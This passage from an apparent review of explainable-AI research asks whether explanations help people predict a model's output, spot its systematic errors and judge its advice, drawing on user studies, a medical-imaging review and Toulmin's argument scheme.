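Explanations most clearly improve people's ability to predict a system's output, but this outcome is the least informative about whether to follow the system's advice. Mueller and colleagues recommend asking people to predict an AI's answers and then interviewing them to study their mental models of it. *Transferable XAI* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which participants who had received explanations estimated the output more accurately than those who had not. The study scored the estimates against the explainer's output. If an explainer is a surrogate for the model, someone could learn to predict the explainer well and still be wrong about the model when the two disagree.

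Being able to predict a system helps people make better decisions if it lets them anticipate the system's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026) designed an experiment using a readable model with systematic errors, so that participants who identified the errors could compensate for them. They measured prediction accuracy, understanding of the model, and error identification separately. In a pilot with 42 people, one group could discuss the model's explanations with a conversational assistant, and the other used a question-and-answer assistant. Both groups outperformed the model, but neither did better than the other. Because both had assistance, the pilot does not show how much it contributed to their success. Participants engaged only modestly with the assistants, which fits what Gilbert had noticed almost forty years earlier.

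### Whether the older findings carry over

The finding that explanations make advice more acceptable has held up fairly well. In the review of medical imaging, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. In one study trust fell, justifiably, because the explanations marked the wrong parts of the image.

The advantage of justifications over traces is harder to transfer. Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance. This need not contradict Ye and Johnson, because Haag measured decisions, they measured acceptance, and the explanations differed too. Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, which all describe how a model behaves. None of them gives a reason why the pattern it learned is right, so the comparison included nothing equivalent to the justifications that persuaded the auditors.

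For a similar reason, the improvements in performance and learning that Gregor and Benbasat found may not carry over. A physician can remember one of MYCIN's rules and apply it to the next patient, but may not learn anything as reusable from a feature attribution for one patient.

Toulmin's scheme also shows how a justification could improve a decision by making advice less acceptable. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model's asthma rule could give the data (the patient has asthma) and the warrant (such patients die less often). The backing is that those patients had received intensive care, and a physician who knew that would not send the patient home.
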